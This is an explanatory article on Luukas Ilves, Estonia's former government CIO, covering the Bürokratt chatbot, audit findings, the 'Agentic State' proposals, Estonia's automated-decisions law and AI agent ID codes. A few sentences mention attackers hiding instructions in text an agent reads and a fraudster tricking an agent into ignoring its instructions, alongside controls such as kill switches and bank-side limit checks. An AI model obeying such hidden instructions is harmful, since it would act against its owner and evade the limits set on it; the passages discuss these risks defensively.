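# Luukas Ilves on AI in the digital state and AI geopolitics

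## Who is Luukas Ilves, and what did he do with AI in Estonia's government?

Luukas Kristjan Ilves is an Estonian technology policy official. He was the Estonian government's chief information officer (CIO) from 2022 to 2024 and then advised Ukraine's government on AI and digital transformation. His best-known idea is the "agentic state", a government redesigned around AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by acting in other systems with little human intervention. *The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025) describes the coming change as being as important as the invention of the bureaucratic state in the 19th century. As CIO, Ilves had been in charge of one of the world's most developed digital states, meaning a government whose services, registers and internal work run on shared digital systems. The state's most ambitious AI project in those years,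 a virtual assistant called Bürokratt, delivered much less than its planners had announced.

### Career

Ilves studied international relations at Stanford University, returned to Estonia for military service and took his first job in the policy planning department of the defence ministry. A few months later, the official responsible for cyber policy went on family leave, and Ilves took over the cyber portfolio. He told this story in *Luukas Kristjan Ilves, advisor to the deputy Prime Minister of Ukraine*, an interview with Pearce (2025) for the trade publication TechInformed. He still calls himself a generalist rather than a technologist. He compares his position to that of people who make nuclear weapons policy, who need some grasp of physics but don't have to be physicists.

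He then held posts in Tallinn and Brussels. He headed international affairs at the Estonian Information System Authority (RIA), the agency for e-government and cyber security, and worked on the staff of European Commission vice-president Neelie Kroes, according to Creative Destruction Lab's *Luukas Ilves*. He also spent four years as digital counsellor at Estonia's Permanent Representation to the EU. When Estonia held the presidency of the EU Council in 2017, he led the Council's legislative work on telecommunications, data and cyber security.

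After almost ten years as an official, he became deputy director of the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, and later head of strategy at Guardtime, an Estonian cybersecurity company, where he worked with governments on cloud adoption, trustworthy AI and digital sovereignty (a state's ability to control the technology and data it depends on). He also chaired a Council of Europe expert committee on AI and human rights. So he came to the CIO's post with much more experience in writing rules for technology and selling it to governments than in building it.

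He took office at the beginning of 2022 and left in late February 2024. That June he stood for the European Parliament for the Reform Party and received 5,157 votes. In his campaign statement, quoted by ERR News in *Luukas Kristjan Ilves to run for Reform Party at European elections*, he warned that the United States and China were leaving Europe behind in an AI-based economic revolution.

Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's deputy prime minister and minister of digital transformation, later made him an adviser on AI and digital reform, as UNN's *Estonian government digitalization expert becomes Fedorov's advisor* reported. Ilves may not still hold that post. The programme for a talk he gave on 6 May 2026, V2 Security's *The Agentic State* (2026), calls him a current adviser to the Ukrainian government. The International Bar Association (IBA, 2026) lists him for a session on 13 November 2026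 only under "The Agentic State, Tallinn", the organisation that now promotes his ideas to public leaders. Speakers often give a single affiliation, so the later listing is weak evidence that the advisory work has ended. Ilves is also a non-resident fellow of the International Centre for Defence and Security, a think tank in Tallinn.

### What a government CIO decides

Estonia's government CIO is a senior civil servant, whose formal title in Ilves's time was deputy secretary general for digital development at the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications. His predecessor, Siim Sikkut, held the post from 2017. Sikkut described the work in Silicon Republic's *Estonia’s CIO on how the country remains a digital leader in Europe* (2022) as setting strategy and policy, launching and steering the larger projects, and regulating digital government and cyber security. The post also covered telecommunications.

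Ilves said a few months into his job as CIO that the role does not include deciding what a hospital or a tax office should do with technology (e-Governance Conference, *What's next for digital public services in Estonia?*, 2022). People in healthcare, culture or public safety were to bring the vision, and his office would contribute infrastructure, data and design. He thought Estonian services worked well but looked dated beside the best private ones.

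This division of labour matters in judging his record, because an AI project could go only as far as the agencies were willing to take it. Many agencies were not ready. Of the 48 ministries and other large organisations that answered the survey behind the National Audit Office of Estonia's *Overview of the development of AI solutions in public sector organisations* (2025), 37 had no strategy or action plan for AI.

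The post was hard to fill after Ilves left. The candidate chosen in the first competition declined, and there was no suitable candidate in the second. ERR News' *Replacement deputy secretary general for digital development may be scrapped* reported that Liisa Pakosta, the minister for justice and digital affairs, then considered replacing the post with a narrower job. She wanted fewer managers and doubted that public-sector pay would attract anyone able to cover so wide a field.

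### What existed before he took office

Most Estonian digital services rely on two older systems, the e-ID and X-Road, and AI services depend on them too. People use the e-ID, a state-issued digital identity, to log in to services and sign documents. Agencies and companies use X-Road to exchange data securely without one central database, so each register stays with the body that keeps it. A chatbot that explains the general rules for passports needs neither system, but an assistant meant to renew someone's passport needs the e-ID to establish who is asking and X-Road to get that person's record from the right register.

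The government adopted its first national AI strategy on 25 July 2019. It is usually called the kratt strategy, after a creature of Estonian folklore that works for its master. Officials also use "kratt" for any AI application in government. According to the OECD, the government planned to invest at least €10 million between 2019 and 2021 in state and company use of AI, skills and research, and the legal framework. It also wanted 50 AI uses in place by 2020. The CIO's office steered the strategy, so Ilves became responsible for it when he took the post.

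The reported number of AI projects grew quickly, though the counts may be unreliable. Hunt reported in *Estonian citizens to access public services through virtual assistants* that the public sector had 27 AI solutions in 2020, and in January 2022 Sikkut spoke of about 100 "working or in development". The ministry's public list later passed 130, but the National Audit Office found that it included tools that agencies had already dropped. Several specialists also told the auditors that some of the other tools could not learn from data and were just automation.

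Ilves gives SnowAI as an example of an early pilot. The state put cameras on intercity buses to get a live picture of snow cover, and developers trained an algorithm to estimate snow levels from the images. Ilves says it helped the country deal with heavier snowfalls. (The auditors list a snow-cover tool used for weather monitoring at the Environment Agency, which is probably the same system.) Like most Estonian government AI of the period, SnowAI did one narrow task that did not involve working out what a person wanted. Other examples are a model that flags suspicious VAT refund claims and software that recognises mown fields in satellite data.

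Bürokratt was a much larger project. The government published the concept in 2020 under the name #KrattAI. According to Verdict, the paper opened with an imagined scene in which an AI assistant talks with a woman and renews her passport. The plan was for people to deal with the state this way from any device, through whichever virtual assistant they already used. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) observed that public discussion at the time focused mainly on the benefits of such systems. By the time Ilves arrived, Sikkut's team had run several proofs of concept and drawn up a roadmap for 2021–2022. According to Horton's *Estonia launches world’s first virtual AI-assistant for public services* (2021), the ministry had also announced that Bürokratt would go live in 2022 with voice access.

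### How Bürokratt handles a conversation

Bürokratt is a network of chatbots on the websites of public agencies. Each agency has its own assistant, but the network is meant to let people ask questions without knowing which agency is responsible. For example, a resident of Rae Parish, one of the local governments that use Bürokratt, might ask on the parish website whether a new garage needs a building permit, and then ask in the same conversation how to declare the income from renting the garage out. The parish is responsible for the permit, and the Tax and Customs Board for the income declaration.

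In the design that officials set out in 2025, a central classifier (a program that sorts questions by subject) sends the first question to the parish's assistant. That assistant searches documents the parish has chosen as sources, and a large language model writes an answer from the passages it finds, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The classifier sends the second question to the tax board's assistant, which answers from the tax board's own documents. The resident stays in the same chat window throughout. If the assistant cannot help, a human customer service agent takes over. If the resident had asked about the progress of a permit application, the system would have had to ask for a login and check the relevant register, because general documents would not have been enough.

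The first version took more work because staff at each agency had to teach their chatbot a fixed set of questions and answers and update the set by hand. The chatbot could not usefully answer a question outside the set, however simple.

Much of the design was still a plan in 2025. In *Estonia eyes cross-border interoperability for Bürokratt, its ‘Siri of public services’*, the government's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, told Thian that the government intended to set up the language model, a shared knowledge base and the classifier that year, and to turn to personalised AI agents from 2026. Those agents would do what the 2020 concept had described, such as filing the permit application or booking an appointment for the resident.

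### The roll-out and its results

Bürokratt moved from prototype to public use largely during Ilves's term. The first part went live, in text only, on the consumer protection authority's website, and Velsberg told Rocking Robots that he hoped at least fifteen authorities would be connected within twelve months. Computer Weekly's *The birth of Estonia's digital civil servant* (2022) set higher expectations, saying that people would submit applications and make payments by voice, that the assistant would remind them to renew a driving licence, and that the state would save millions of euros.

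Three years later, in May 2025, the National Audit Office counted ten public organisations using Bürokratt, after more than €6 million of development spending. That is over €600,000 per organisation, though the figure should fall as more agencies join, since the software is free to them. Apolitical's *Bürokratt*, a case study for civil servants, puts hosting at about €150 per institution per month, plus charges for using language models. By October 2025 Velsberg put the number of organisations at 18. He runs data policy for the government and contributed to *The Agentic State*, so this is an insider's count, but the growth is consistent with the low cost of joining.

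The number of agencies is a poor measure of success, because a chatbot can be on a website and help hardly anyone. Judging success would require the number of conversations, the share that ended without a human stepping in, and the hours of staff time saved, but Apolitical found few published measures of results. RIA reports that the language-model version gives better answers with less upkeep on id.ee, RIA's e-ID website, where it ran first. That is plausible, but RIA is judging its own product.

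The auditors also found that fewer than 30 AI solutions were in active use across the organisations that answered, and that most of what agencies had built was still in testing and brought no significant savings, better services or faster decisions. Of the 20 organisations that had developed AI, 95% named a lighter workload for staff as a benefit and 45% named lower costs.

Some of the failings date from Ilves's time. The second kratt strategy, for 2022–2023, set a September 2023 deadline for a roadmap for shared AI infrastructure in the government cloud. The ministry missed the deadline, moved the goal into the next strategy and had still not produced the roadmap in 2025. It had also published no report on how it had carried out any of its AI strategies and had not updated its list of projects for two or three years. Without such records, it is difficult to say what the spending of those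 years achieved.

The National Audit Office of Estonia later reported that a parallel audit in several European countries had reached much the same conclusion about public-sector AI. Ilves told Pearce that the Estonian state probably compares badly with an average Fortune 500 company and is "just better than other governments".

### His own verdict

In the same interview, from October 2025, Ilves gave his account of what went wrong. Estonia had a bold vision of agentic AI for government as early as 2018 or 2019, he said, "but it was too soon". (The published transcript has "genetic AI", evidently a mishearing.) Engineers began building it with tools that predated GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. When much better models arrived, the government took a while to realise how much more was possible. By then it had put money into systems that were very new but "already legacy".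 He counts the shift to AI among the work he is proudest of, but concedes that it "isn't an achievement yet".

The history of Bürokratt supports Ilves's explanation as far as the technology goes. Large language models made its hand-taught chatbots obsolete, and RIA has been replacing them. But the explanation is also comfortable for a former CIO, since it puts most of the blame on timing, and the auditors' survey only partly supports it. When asked why planned AI projects had never reached development, seven organisations cited a lack of money and skills, while two cited imprecise models or failed attempts, which better technology might fix.

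EU grants paid for much of the development but usually could not cover maintenance, so an agency could build a working tool and then have no budget to keep it running. Of the 48 organisations, 38 rated the quality of their own data as poor or merely satisfactory. In the health information system, for instance, doctors enter much of the patient data as free text, which is hard for machines to process. A newer language model may process such text better than the tools of 2019 did, but it cannot supply missing records or correct wrong ones.

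## How does he think AI agents will change government?

In version 1.0 of *The Agentic State* (May 2025), Ilves and colleagues argue that earlier digitisation, the kind of reform he ran as CIO, replaced paper and front offices with web forms, apps and portals but left the organisation behind them unchanged. They expect AI agents to change the organisation too, because an agent can take over some of officials' work, such as reading a file, checking it against the rules, asking for missing documents and drafting a decision.

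The state they have in mind would pursue outcomes instead of following procedures. It would tailor services to each person, act in real time, and arrange for others to provide public goods rather than provide them itself. They contrast this with a bureaucracy that is "consistent and formulaic". But consistency also protects people, since someone whose claim fails can point to a neighbour in the same position whose claim succeeded. They also promise that agents will apply inclusive rules more consistently than human systems do. Services could be both tailored and consistent if one rule gives different help to people in different circumstances, but then somebody has to check that circumstances alone explain the differences.

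### From ten layers to twelve

Version 1.0 came from the Global Government Technology Centre Berlin, with Ilves as lead author and three contributors. They divided the work of government into ten areas, which they call functional layers. For each, they described present practice and a vision, and listed open questions. The second edition followed on 9 October 2025 at the Tallinn Digital Summit. Manuel Kilian, who runs the Berlin centre, joined Ilves as lead author. More than 20 people contributed, including Fedorov, Pakosta and Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer.

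| May 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Service delivery and user experience | Public service design |
| Internal workflows | Government workflows |
| Policy and rulemaking | Policy and rulemaking |
| Compliance and reporting | Regulatory compliance |
| Crisis response and resilience | Crisis response |
| Public procurement | Public procurement |
| Data governance, management and operations | Data and privacy |
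| Tech stack | Tech stack |
| Leadership; workforce and culture (two layers) | People, culture and leadership (one layer) |
| – | Agent governance |
| – | Cybersecurity |
| – | Public finance |

In October Ilves and colleagues also regrouped the layers. The first six in the table are areas where they expect agents to bring visible results, and those results depend on the other six. Procurement, one of the "foundations" in May, moved to the first group.

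The additions fill gaps in version 1.0, which had left AI safety aside and mentioned controls, such as a register of authorised agents with kill switches, mainly as parts of the technology. The agent governance layer covers tamper-resistant records of what an agent did, explanations of its decisions and ways to reach a human. The discussion of cybersecurity covers attackers who hide instructions in text that an agent reads, or who pass off their own agent as an official one. Public finance became a separate layer because the cost of agents varies with use and results, which fits badly with fixed budgets.

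### Service delivery

Many governments now group their online services around "life events" such as a birth, a new job or retirement, so that a parent can register a child and claim benefits in one place. Designers have to build each bundle by hand. Even in Estonia, redesigning the services for a major event such as a birth cost millions of euros, according to version 1.0.

Ilves wants an AI agent to assemble a service when someone asks for it. If a storm damaged someone's house, they would tell the agent, which would file the insurance claim, apply for relief funds and schedule inspections, working across agencies, banks, insurers and builders. Legislators would still set the rules and budgets. Ilves said in Tallinn on the eve of the October summit that the agent could belong to the government, or it could be on a person's own smartphone and use public services without going through a website.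 Defense One reported his remarks in *Why Ukraine and Estonia are embracing government by AI*. Either version would do much more than Bürokratt, which mainly answers questions.

The authors describe a single mother who is not a citizen as an example of someone whom life-event services fail. She gives birth outside her own jurisdiction, has no secure housing and needs urgent medical care. A birth service offers her the help its designers foresaw, which is child registration, parental leave and benefits. It may also assume that she has a local e-ID, a registered address and an employer in the country's records. If she lacks them, she drops out of the automated process at the first form. The service does not cover housing or treatment, so she has to find the right offices herself and explain her situation at each one.

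The authors take her case no further, but the rest of their design suggests what an agent would have to do. It would first need facts:

- who she is, and which document proves it
- where she has health insurance, and whether it covers care where she is now
- what her residence status is, and which authority registers the birth
- where she and the baby will sleep once the hospital discharges them

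The agent could fetch some of this from registers with her consent. The rest would have to come from her, perhaps in a phone call in her own language.

The agent would then have to put the tasks in order. Treatment comes first, and shelter has to be ready before the day of discharge. Registration comes next, because benefit claims usually depend on it. The agent would check her circumstances against the eligibility rules and file the straightforward applications. It would also decide what to tell each office. The housing service needs the discharge date but not the diagnosis, and a mother may not ask for a bed if she fears that asking will alert the migration authority. Her case shows why the authors want access rules that apply to individual fields of a record.

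People would still make many of the decisions. A doctor decides on treatment, an official has to settle a disputed residence status, and a housing officer chooses who gets the last emergency room. Under the paper's scheme, humans handle the most complex and novel cases, and hers is plainly one. The agent would therefore probably help in modest but useful ways, by completing her file, preventing missed deadlines, and giving her one explanation instead of several. It cannot create a flat or query a foreign register that offers it no connection. Version 1.0 of the paper does not discuss international interoperability in depth.

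Her case also casts doubt on the claim that agents will provide endlessly customised services at "zero marginal cost". Running the models costs money, and the doctor, the official and the housing officer cost far more. Easier access may also bring in many more applications. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *AI and Public Administration*, call such surges "agentic flooding" and warn that measures to contain them could make access less fair. Some of the extra applicants would be people entitled to help who had given up on the forms. They would benefit, but nobody would have budgeted for the added expense.

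### Internal workflows

Ilves and his co-authors see much digitisation inside government as "PDFication", in which agencies copied slow paper procedures into digital form and saved little time. They cite a survey from Appian, a company that sells process automation software, in which 94% of UK civil servants reported inefficient processes. Conventional automation also stops working when a case requires discretion or the relevant facts are in scanned letters and free-text notes.

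Their alternative is to give an agent a target instead of a procedure, such as approving 90% of construction permits within ten days while rigorously enforcing zoning and climate standards. The agent would read each application, check it against the rules and issue a draft permit. It would change its approach if it fell behind the target. Officials would move from processing files to handling exceptions, overseeing the important decisions and adjusting the targets.

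How they word the target then matters a great deal. If 20% of applications break the zoning rules, an agent can't approve 90% of all applications and still enforce the rules. A target for decisions, whether approvals or refusals, would avoid the conflict. Another of the authors' examples is an agent that processes routine benefit claims with over 97% accuracy. For an agency with 100,000 claims a year, that standard would still allow almost 3,000 wrong decisions, many of them affecting people with little money to fall back on.

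Those people would want to reach an official. The authors ask whether the "right to a human" should be absolute or should come with a disincentive, such as a longer wait, so that heavy use does not make the automated system unviable. They leave the question open. A longer wait would do the most harm to people whom the agent had wrongly refused.

### Rulemaking

Legislators often leave a law unchanged for years after passing it, so benefit formulas fall behind prices and environmental limits fall behind the science. Ilves and his co-authors propose "living laws", under which legislators would set broad goals and agents would keep adjusting the specific thresholds and requirements, with little or no human intervention. They suggest that such mandates could replace much of what laws and regulations now contain.

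A city, for instance, might instruct its agent to bring particulate pollution below the level that harms health at the lowest total cost. The city's agent would then negotiate with local companies' agents over who cuts how much, in something like a continuous market. The October edition adds a way to test rules before they take effect. According to *Vision Paper*, a reader's summary of that edition on a personal website, the authors want governments to write law as executable logic and test it on digital twins (computer models of real systems) and simulated populations, then monitor compliance and results once it is in force.

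This is the most radical of the proposals and the least supported. A factory owner choosing a new filter needs to know what the limit will be in five years, which is harder to predict if agents keep adjusting it. Voters also need to know whom to blame for a bad rule. The authors want people to be able to contest or override high-risk decisions, and they suggest that appeals and complaints could inform the adjustments. They ask, but do not answer, why their plan should succeed when evidence-based policymaking and earlier attempts at "law as code" struggled.

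In Tallinn, Ilves was more cautious. He said governments cannot yet "hand an entire policy area to the AI" and probably will not be able to for a while. In social policy, for example, an agent might process benefit claims, but humans would have to decide how the policy should change. He described this as a limit on what AI can do at present and did not say that people should always make that choice, so the limit could shift as models improve.

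### Procurement paid by outcome

Ilves and his co-authors complain that public buyers often specify an old solution in the tender instead of describing the problem, which shuts out newer companies. Budget rules favour one-off purchases, although cloud software works best with continuing payments. In Tallinn, Ilves called procurement "broken for perfectly good reasons", because the rules that slow it exist to prevent corruption and protect competition.

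He expects agents to change how governments buy and what they buy. An agent would look for needs that several agencies share, scan the market, help small suppliers with their bids and negotiate within limits on price and risk. Governments would pay for results instead of staff hours or software. One contract in version 1.0 would require a supplier to process each building permit within five days with at least 97% legal accuracy. Another would require the supplier to answer 95% of citizens' queries in under 30 seconds, with at least 90% satisfaction.

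The authors put public procurement at 11–12% of world GDP, or about $13 trillion, which is a third of public spending. They write that if half of routine decisions and frontline work moved to contracts of this kind, the share of public spending open to procurement could rise to well over half, but they show no calculation for that figure.

Payment by outcome also creates perverse incentives. A supplier paid for each compliant permit earns nothing for a justified refusal, and one paid for each violation detected has a reason to find violations. The authors ask how to avoid these incentives but don't offer a contract that would. They say governments may rent computing power and share the development of common tools, but the layer that holds the binding rules, the audit and the power to shut an agent down must stay in public hands.

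### The evidence for large savings

According to version 1.0, governments that have mastered technology outperform the rest in cost, efficiency and service by multiples rather than single-digit percentages. It cites for this another paper by Ilves, *The End of Bureaucracy*, which compares Germany with Estonia and its Baltic neighbours. Ilves published that paper in May 2025 with the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is affiliated with Germany's liberal Free Democratic Party.

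Bathke (2025) reported in *How Estonia outpaced the rest of Europe at digitalization* that Estonia spends one-sixth as much per head as Germany on collecting taxes. Over 90% of Estonians use digital public services, compared with about 62% of Germans, and 90% use their e-ID for them, compared with fewer than 10% in Germany. Ilves attributes part of the difference to shared systems. Biometric Update's *Estonia has many digital service delivery lessons for Germany* quotes him explaining that central platforms for identity and data exchange make new services cheaper for each agency, especially small ones. He advises Germany to open its platforms to banks, utilities and other private users.

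The tax figure does show a multiple, but not how much of it comes from technology, because Estonia also has lower wages than Germany and a much simpler income tax. Belgium offers a cleaner comparison because both of its figures come from the same country. Ilves told Bathke that between 10% and 20% of Belgians used the old e-ID, while 80% use the mobile version that banks and telecoms companies introduced. That is strong evidence that a convenient e-ID attracts users, but little evidence about savings. All of these figures describe ordinary digital government, so they aren't evidence about agents, though they do support building the e-ID and data exchange that agents would need.

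### Results and expectations

AI itself has little track record. In the October edition, Ilves and his co-authors cite deployments such as document sorting in Estonia's e-Justice portal, Ukraine's Diia.AI assistant and the systems banks use to monitor transactions. These are working systems, but sorting documents and flagging payments are much narrower tasks than running a permit office. The 90% permit target, the living laws and the growth in procurement are all expectations.

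Version 1.0 acknowledges that no playbook exists, that even the most digitally advanced administrations are only beginning to experiment, and that many AI transformation efforts, "as done today, are bound to fail". It cites a 2024 study by Ryseff, De Bruhl and Newberry of the research organisation RAND on why AI projects fail, and the example of Klarna, a payments company that returned to hiring people after putting AI first. It advises governments to watch what works in business and copy it. By October, Ilves and his co-authors were stressing the risks of delay. They warned that private intermediaries would fill the gaps in public services and that governments would end up with systems built around commercial priorities.

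Later work has focused on where governments should begin. The World Economic Forum's Kelly Ommundsen, quoted in *Where should governments start with agentic AI?*, says that nearly half of 70 core government functions are both high-impact and achievable in the near term. The functions that ranked lowest for readiness require interpretation and strategic judgment, which fits the limit Ilves gave in Tallinn. This is an assessment of potential, though, and the Forum helped launch the Berlin centre that published version 1.0. The Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026) includes a warning that governments risk investing in the wrong places and launching pilots that never scale.

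Progress in AI has supported Ilves's view of the technology. He and his co-authors acknowledged being somewhat optimistic about reliability, but they assumed no breakthrough beyond the tools of spring 2025. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported up to 27 hours for public models. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the later one used a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

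They also don't show that an agent could run a permit office. METR's tasks are largely software work, and its measure uses a 50% success rate, far below the 97% in the authors' own examples. Governments also face obstacles that better models don't remove. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* lists skills shortages, outdated systems, poor data governance and fragmented funding, much the same problems that auditors found in Estonia.

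### The objection about trust

At the Tallinn summit, Defense One asked several participants whether the United States could follow Estonia, and they were not optimistic. One said that a government can reform itself for AI only where citizens have a lot of trust in it, and that the United States "just does not have that right now". The participants spoke on background, so this is the opinion of a few unnamed people, but it points to a weakness in the argument. Ilves and his co-authors treat falling trust as a reason to reform the state, but if the participant is right, the state needs trust before it can reform.

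The Belgian e-ID suggests that convenience can win people over quickly. But logging in to a bank with a state-recognised identity takes much less trust than letting an agent read your records and rule on your benefits. A government with little public trust could start with tasks where a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse, such as reminders or help with forms, and let people judge the results before giving agents any power to decide.

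## How far has Estonia followed this plan, and who answers for an agent's mistakes?

By the summer of 2026, Estonia had passed a law on automated decisions and had decided to give AI agents their own official identities. Ilves's central proposal, an agent that deals with several agencies on a person's behalf, was still a plan. When a state system makes a wrong decision, the agency that runs it is responsible, just as it is for an official's mistake. Responsibility is much less clear when the agent belongs to a private person or company.

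### What runs and what is planned

Estonian agencies already issue some decisions without an official. One example is the motor vehicle tax decision, described in the minutes of a 4 June committee meeting of Estonia's parliament (Riigikogu, 2026). The decision is already valid as a register entry containing its content, addressee, date and payment deadlines. The system creates a separate document only when someone downloads the decision. Software like this presumably applies fixed rules to data the state already holds, which is far simpler than what Ilves expects of an agent.

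AI applications are harder to count. In *Unlocking AI's potential*, an essay for the e-Governance Academy in Tallinn, Ilves writes that the Estonian government has more than 140 AI uses and that most of them contribute to day-to-day work. The auditors found fewer than 30 in active use, though organisations that did not answer their survey may account for part of the gap.

RIA is developing a shared control system for agents, called Aruait. According to RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, people will be able to authorise their own agents to apply for permits, submit documents and communicate with government registers. RIA warns that public services could otherwise depend on foreign proprietary products, a warning similar to the one about private intermediaries in *The Agentic State*. The programme for RIA's *Aruait Info Day* (2026), held on 12 June, listed the pilots and procurements as upcoming.

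Progress on rulemaking is more modest. In June parliament created the legal basis for Sätla, a database in which officials will draft bills and the public can follow them until publication. It is expected to save 1,855 working days a year, or roughly eight full-time jobs. Sätla should make it easier for people to write laws, and its data may allow more automation later. So far, the system has little in common with the "living laws" that Ilves and his co-authors want agents to keep adjusting.

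### The law on automated decisions

Parliament passed the bill on automated administrative decisions on 17 June 2026 by 46 votes to 7, with 2 abstentions (Riigikogu, *Protokoll nr 110*, 2026). An earlier bill had lapsed when the previous parliament's term ended in 2023, while Ilves was CIO. Agencies had therefore been automating decisions for years without a general law on the limits.

The Supreme Court had ruled on permits issued by an algorithm, in a case that Pilving, who chairs its administrative law chamber, described in slides for a talk in Kyiv. The Environmental Board's system issued tens of thousands of permits a year and could issue one within seconds. Some of them concerned land in a green network, an area whose natural value the authorities have to take into account. The municipality had set no specific conditions for protecting it, so the board had broad discretion, but nobody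 had programmed the system to consider the area's environmental requirements. The court declared those permits unlawful. It also held that a decision made by an algorithm is an administrative act, subject to the same general principles as any other.

An agency therefore can't defend a bad decision by blaming its software. But somebody has to notice the mistake and challenge it. The applicants in the permit case had no reason to complain because they got what they wanted, so in cases like theirs, neighbours or environmental groups have to object.

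According to the Riigikogu, the new act requires agencies to clearly notify people how an automated procedure works, so that they know why they received a decision and how to contest it. The committee's text also gives people the right to be heard and the right to contact an official personally, though the latter will be of little use if agencies keep too few officials to respond. Ilves and his co-authors had left open whether such a "right to a human" should carry a disincentive.

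The main dispute in committee was over which decisions a machine may make alone. The government's original text required a special law where the official has discretion or where the rule contains a vague legal term. An office has discretion when, for example, a rule says it "may" reduce someone's benefit, because it can choose whether to do so. If the rule instead says that the benefit ends when a person refuses a job "without good reason", the office has no choice about the result, but it has to decide what counts as a good reason.

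The committee kept the requirement for a special law to automate decisions that involve discretion, but dropped it for decisions that involve vague terms. Illimar Pärnamägi of the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs argued that the original restriction was too tight, because vague terms could block automation even where it was feasible. The conservative opposition party Isamaa wanted to ban automated decisions in both situations, but its amendment lost 6 to 1.

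The narrower restriction matters a lot for AI agents. Older software could not judge whether caring for a sick parent was a good reason to turn down a job. A language model can produce an answer, and that answer may decide the case as surely as an exercise of discretion would. Under the committee's text, an agency would not need a special law to use a model this way. *Arvamus Haldusmenetluse seaduse muutmise seaduse eelnoule*, a university's opinion on the draft, argued that the explanatory memorandum paid too little attention to the effects on fundamental rights.

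Parliament would have to approve the automation of discretionary decisions one area at a time. That would slow down the permit-office agent that Ilves and his co-authors describe, at least where the office can choose whether to grant a permit.

The committee also considered a request from the Supreme Court's administrative judges for an electronic seal on automated decisions. The seal proves which agency a document came from and that it existed in that form at a particular time. The ministry thought existing law was enough, and the committee heard that nobody had assessed in detail what automatic sealing would mean for the state's systems. The committee adopted the requirement anyway, except for decisions that an agency may announce informally.

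### A payment under an AI ID code

The seal identifies the agency behind a decision, but it can't show which agent acted for a private person or what that agent was allowed to do. Today an agent usually logs in as its owner and has all of the owner's access, as The Next Web's *Estonia wants to give every AI agent its own ID number* explains. A bank or agency may be unable to tell the agent from its owner.

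The AI ID code is meant to give an agent its own official digital identity. Prime minister Kristen Michal backed the idea in June 2026. According to the Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), an owner should be able to specify that an agent may only view data, prepare a document, draw up a payment or act within a financial limit.

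Suppose the owner of a small building firm lets an agent draw up payments of up to €500, but keeps the right to approve them. An invoice for €480 arrives. The agent presents its code to the bank, and the bank's system checks:

- which agent is making the request, and for which firm
- whether the firm's authorisation is still valid
- whether it covers drawing up a payment of this size

The bank accepts the draft, and the owner approves it. If the agent tried to draft a payment of €700, or to send the €480 without approval, the bank would refuse. Either way, there would be a record of who had authorised what.

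Suppose the invoice was forged and the €480 went to a fraudster. The record shows that the agent stayed within its powers and that the owner approved the payment, but not who should bear the loss. The owner might argue that the agent should have noticed an unfamiliar account number, and the company that made the agent might reply that the owner gave the final approval. Michal said it must be clear "who is ultimately responsible", but the government's announcement contains no rule for dividing the loss. Existing contract and payment law would probably have to settle the dispute, though the record would at least give a court better evidence.

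A limit of €500 per payment would not stop ten forged invoices of €480 each, so the owner would also need a daily or monthly cap. If the agent handed part of the job to a second agent, the code would have to show whether the owner had allowed that and which agent made the mistake.

The limits also depend on who enforces them. A fraudster may trick an agent into ignoring its instructions, but the bank's check would still apply. The title of ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent's leash in the receiving system* suggests such a design. ComplexDiscovery also mentions a draft Estonian register of agent codes. *The Agentic State* had proposed such a register, with kill switches. If an owner or an authority could cancel an agent's code, every connected bank and agency could refuse that agent, though it might keep running elsewhere.

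Ilves plausibly had some influence on the government's proposal, since he published his version a year earlier and Velsberg, the government's chief data officer, contributed to it. But the similarity doesn't prove that the government took the idea from him. The government credits the proposal to the advisory board of Eesti.ai, the prime minister's programme for AI adoption, and does not mention Ilves. Global Government Forum's report on the codes, *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities* (2026), names him only as a guest on a podcast about agents.

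### Eesti.ai and its critics

Michal launched Eesti.ai on 27 January 2026, with education, healthcare and security as its first priorities. The initiative aims to double the value of Estonians' work by 2035 and grow the economy by 50% in ten years, according to the Government of Estonia's *Government launched the Eesti.ai initiative together with leading entrepreneurs* (2026). Markus Villig, the founder of the ride-hailing company Bolt, chairs the board. The other Estonian members named at the launch were Taavi Madiberk, Sten Tamkivi, Linnar Viik and Kaspar Korjus; Ilves was not among them.

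In June parliament approved €10.98 million for the programme's projects. The programme is meant to reach much further than Bürokratt, but this is less than twice what Bürokratt had cost to develop by 2025. Most projects were still in analysis, market consultation or tendering. The most advanced was a training scheme, which had held 35 workshops for about 1,200 people and aimed to reach 10,000 by the end of the year.

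The board also heard from the Institute of the Estonian Language, which tests how well language models handle Estonian. It found that quality varies and that simpler, cheaper models often do worse. An agency that chose a model mainly on price might therefore give worse service to people who write to it in Estonian.

Soon after the launch, Burns (2026), an AI specialist, objected in *Five men and an algorithm* that the board had no women, ethicists, sociologists or legal scholars, and nobody with deep experience of building or researching AI. She cited an article in which Tamkivi described one future where automation destroys the tax base and another where a small group of AI-enabled workers holds the economy hostage. Burns argued that these are questions about tax, inequality and the social contract, and that nobody on the board was equipped to answer them. She compared the board with the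 US National AI Advisory Committee, whose 27 members include people from universities and civil society.

The government's announcement supports her count, since all five Estonians it names are men. It also describes an international council with members from research institutions but does not name them, so the full board may be broader than the one she criticised. Her point about lawyers matters for the AI ID code because entrepreneurs can judge well whether businesses would use it, but dividing liability for an agent's mistake is a legal problem. Ministry lawyers could work on that later, though by then the board might already have settled much of the design.

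Burns was criticising the government's programme, in which Ilves had no announced role. But her demand for people who can examine the social effects of AI also applies to his plan, because the plan would give agents much more of the state's work.

### Bias, trust and openness

Ilves had dealt with such concerns as chair of the Council of Europe's expert committee on AI and human rights, and he returned to them after leaving office. In e-Governance Academy's *AI in government to drive prosperity and innovation*, an account of a podcast interview, he warns that flawed data can reproduce and even amplify inequality when AI helps allocate housing or healthcare. His essay gives the example of a British organ donation algorithm that, he writes, went wrong because of its simplistic design and lack of feedback loops for catching errors. He also acknowledges that most Estonians surveyed broadly support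 AI that makes services more convenient but hesitate to take humans out of decisions.

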